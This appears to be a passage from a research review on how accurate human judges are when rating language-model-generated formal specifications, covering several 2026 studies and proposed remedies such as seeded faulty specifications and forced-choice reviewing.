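Researchers who generate specifications with language models still use human judgments to show that the specifications are correct. These judgments can be informative, but they are stronger evidence when the researchers also report how often the judges are wrong.

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes formal specifications for C code. Seventeen graduate students trained in the specification language rated 70 specifications from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one. The new program's specifications averaged 4.07 for how well they captured what the code was meant to do, compared with 3.92 for those from an older program, SpecGen, and 3.95 for the researchers' own reference specifications. The differences were not significant.

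Ma and colleagues conclude that users find their specifications accurate. But on the full set of test programs, an automatic verifier had accepted 83% of SpecGen's statements and found that they covered 60% of the reference specifications. The figures for the new program were 97% and 76%. The students gave much lower ratings to the two weakest programs, which covered less than a third of the references, so they could identify poor specifications but not tell good ones from perfect ones. The 14 functions in the user study may have been easier than the rest, because the researchers chose only functions that every program could handle.

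Researchers also use human ratings to check automatic measures. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a program that scores how adequately a specification describes its code. Two PhD students rated 100 specifications, and the program's verdict matched theirs on 67. If the students were always right, the program was right 67% of the time. If they were right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated to the program's, the program would have to be right 84% of the time to match them as often. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth without measuring the students' accuracy.

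The information reviewers see before judging also matters. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits a program had made to a specification and found that five introduced incorrect claims. The expert had access to AI-prepared assessments, which could have drawn attention to real errors or encouraged agreement with the AI. A second reviewer judged whether pairs of questions had the same meaning without seeing the program's verdicts, which is a safer design.

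*LeanSide* (2026) reports a study of a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into a formal language and back into words. The researchers asked students whether each restatement matched what they had meant. Students are the best available judges of what they meant, but a student who misunderstands a concept may accept a restatement with the same misunderstanding.

In *AuXSpec* (2026), one author read all 300 reference problems in a test set without help from any AI model and compared each part with its description. The team confirmed errors in 22 problems, 21 of which the review had found. Attempts to prove theorems about the same problems exposed few of these errors. Only three of the 14 problems with faulty specifications were caught by both the review and the proofs. This supports keeping a human reader even when proofs are available. The share of all errors that the reader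 caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many both methods missed.

### Remedies and which ones researchers have tested

Siu, Hurley and their colleagues suggest several ways to make reviewers more accurate. Most of them remain untested on people judging STL specifications.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tests with STL reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer wording or decision trees | Misread notation | 2023: no detectable gain |
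| Reviewers construct example runs | Stopping at the first winning run | 2024: no detectable gain |
| Software finds edge cases | Runs that nobody thinks of | None |
| Reviewers choose the valid specification from several | Leaning toward approval | None |
| Training in finding loopholes | Looking for wins instead of losses | None |
| Reviewers from auditing or law | Looking for wins instead of losses | None |
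| Seeded faulty specifications | Unknown accuracy of a reviewer | Scored participants in both experiments, but did not select reviewers |

Asking reviewers to choose among specifications should help somewhat, even if they have no bias toward approval. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, assumes that a reviewer forms an unreliable impression of how sound a specification looks and approves it if the impression passes a threshold. Under this model, a reviewer who is right 65% of the time on single specifications would pick the valid one of two about 71% of the time. This gain requires one of the two to be valid. If neither is, a forced choice guarantees a bad approval, and allowing "neither" as an answer lets reviewers go back to approving a specification because it looks good enough.

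In a follow-up to Kaufman and Murali's experiment, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. When they judged one incorrect, they usually worked through an example on which it failed (18 of 29 cases), but mostly to confirm an existing suspicion. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that looked right. Training in finding loopholes could teach reviewers to do this every time. The habit alone may not help, though, because the study found no clear link between the number of strategies a person used and being right.

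The 2024 team suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants because they already look for behavior that obeys the rules but defeats their purpose. Their skill might transfer, particularly if they read specifications in words. But people usually interpret a contract or regulation in light of its purpose, and a robot's planner does not. A lawyer might assume that formula A's safety clause is meant to last for the whole run. Researchers could easily test this by giving the existing specifications to a group of auditors and a group of engineers and comparing how many losing specifications each group catches.

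An organization could seed faulty specifications among real ones to measure how often a particular reviewer approves valid and invalid specifications. These two rates determine how much the reviewer's approval is worth, though measuring them would not directly improve the reviewer's performance. Ten or twenty test cases are too few. Estimating each rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 specifications of each kind, or around 12 hours of work at the pace of the people who drew trajectories in 2024.

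Testing reviewers with seeded faults could be worthwhile, because choosing more skilled reviewers helps more than adding reviewers. If an organization found reviewers who were right 80% of the time on both valid and invalid specifications, four independent approvals instead of eight would be enough to raise a 50% chance that a specification is valid above 99%. A valid specification would receive all the required approvals 41% of the time instead of 3%. But the seeded faults would have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches every planted time-limit error may still approve a specification that omits a hazard the test didn't cover.
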